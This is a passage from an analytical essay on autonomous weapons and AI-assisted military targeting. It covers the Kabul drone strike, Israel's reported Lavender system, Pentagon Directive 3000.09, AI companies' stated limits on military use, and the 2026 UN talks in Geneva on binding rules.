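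On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and then destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. They had mistaken an aid worker loading water containers for a man preparing a bomb. The case supports Arkin's low opinion of human judgement, but it does not show that software would have done better. The operators could see the car, the man and the containers, but they misinterpreted what he was doing, and software would have had to interpret the same video.

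General AI models have weakened Sharkey's point about common sense, because they can use a whole scene to suggest why someone is running. But no published trial has tested soldiers' and machines' judgments of the same surrenders, or the same attacks near civilians, against known answers. Arkin thought machines could eventually outperform humans, and he supported a moratorium until they did.

A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 3 of every 100 strikes, and a machine does so in 1 of every 100. If the machine makes 1,000 strikes where soldiers would have made 100, the number of wrong attacks rises from 3 to 10.

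The case for requiring a human decision assumes that the person really decides. Automation bias and lack of time can reduce approval to pressing a button, and an officer using Maven described accepting one detection after another this way. This is a good reason not to count every click as human control, but it does not show that software can do without a person, because giving people more time, independent information and the authority to refuse can improve their checks.

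In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). An ICRC expert said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

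Part of this objection concerns responsibility. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) sets out the argument that a machine's decision can leave a gap in accountability, because it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible. The usual reply, that the people who built, approved and launched the weapon remain responsible, is legally correct. But a commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested weapon may have committed no crime. Attacks without autonomous weapons can also go unpunished, as when the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

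The rest of the objection is about dignity, and no test result could refute it. It applies to machines that kill people, but hardly at all to those that shoot down missiles. This helps explain why the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people even if they became more accurate. The organisation also objects on practical grounds, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

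### Software that proposes targets to staff

Decision-support systems combine data from many sources and suggest targets, and sometimes weapons, and people decide whether to engage. They therefore fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which SIPRI summarises as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. However, the person deciding may be relying on information that the software has already processed.

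In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, as many as 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

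The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, people had set a limit in advance, as Schmitt suggested, but a very permissive one. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account against the army's records.

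A tank's shape is good evidence of what it is, but membership of an armed group has no visible sign. Software has to infer membership from information such as phone records and contacts, so even perfect image recognition would hardly affect the result.

The number of targets also affects how much judgement people can apply to each one. GZERO Media put Maven at 5,000 targets a day after the Pentagon added language models. Checking each target for 20 seconds would take about 28 hours, which four people working eight-hour shifts could cover in a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people. An armed force that buys the software without adding staff is in practice choosing the shorter check.

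Britain is building a similar system on a national scale. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" in 2027, backed by more than £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Since 2022, British policy has opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and better target recognition would not remove that requirement. But the policy does not set a minimum time or amount of information for each decision.

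*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The missing records are a technical problem as well as a moral one, because without them the ministry cannot find out whether faster targeting leads to more wrong attacks.

### Directive 3000.09

The American directive of 2012 required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. Developers had to test them realistically, including against an enemy who adapts, and show that they would work as intended.

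The directive required senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. It exempted human-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. If an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon lost its communications link, a problem that jamming later made common in Ukraine, it was not to pick targets that no operator had chosen.

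The January 2023 revision kept the requirement for human judgement and the two reviews. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and exempted some supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles against attacks by equipment. Under both versions, the deputy secretary of defense could waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

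The directive's testing rules are based on technical limits, so they would become easier to satisfy as recognition improved. The directive would still require "appropriate" human judgement, but that word has no fixed meaning. For a weapon that searches for ships in a closed stretch of ocean, officials could decide that setting the search area was enough. The directive therefore allows the human role to shrink as confidence in the software grows.

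The White House has ordered a review, which Just Security discussed in July 2026, that may change its 2023 wording. The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

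### What AI companies said about reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. He said that leading AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons and could not match the judgement of trained troops, but that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

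OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The published terms barred the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The company also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board.

Amodei's objection is based on technical limits, and he says better models could remove it. OpenAI's written restriction depends on rules that the Pentagon partly controls, so it would loosen if a new version of Directive 3000.09 required less human judgement. Both companies sell AI and have reasons to look responsible, but Amodei's statement is still notable evidence because he was warning a large customer against a use of his own product.

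### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles affirming that existing law applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* recounts.

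From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings on what an agreement might contain. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, follows the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and adds that a weapon still counts as one if a person set its target parameters beforehand. The advance judgement Schmitt describes could make an attack lawful, but under this definition the weapon would still be autonomous.

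The draft forbids the use of these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It calls on states to provide "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. It also calls for measures against automation bias.

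The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The table shows what happened to four proposals.

| Proposal | Would it still matter if recognition were perfect? | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
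| Predictable and reliable weapons | Partly, because the weapon could still act unpredictably in a new situation | The experts cut these terms in September |
| Human judgement and control | Yes, for proportionality, surrender and changes of plan | The final report kept the requirement |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Yes, because other objects can stop being military without looking different | The restriction had gone by the July draft |
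| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Yes, on moral grounds and because protection does not always show | The July draft contained no such ban |

The cuts removed much of the language about technical performance but kept the general duty of human judgement. States disagree about what that duty requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting a few days after the experts finished, Russia said each state should choose its own methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, an argument similar to Arkin's. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Britain welcomed the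 report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, without calling for a binding treaty.

ThePrint reports that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group of experts, has described a related split over whether existing law leaves gaps in accountability that new rules must close. For states that find existing law sufficient, the remedy is better compliance and testing. If the gaps are real, even a weapon that passed every test would require new rules.

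By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's voting members, or 55 per cent of them. During the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

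The majority did not get its way. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions" was still on the screen. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him outside the closed meeting. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the conference ended with an agreement to work for two more years and no commitment to binding rules.

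The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold thinks that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did so when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties.
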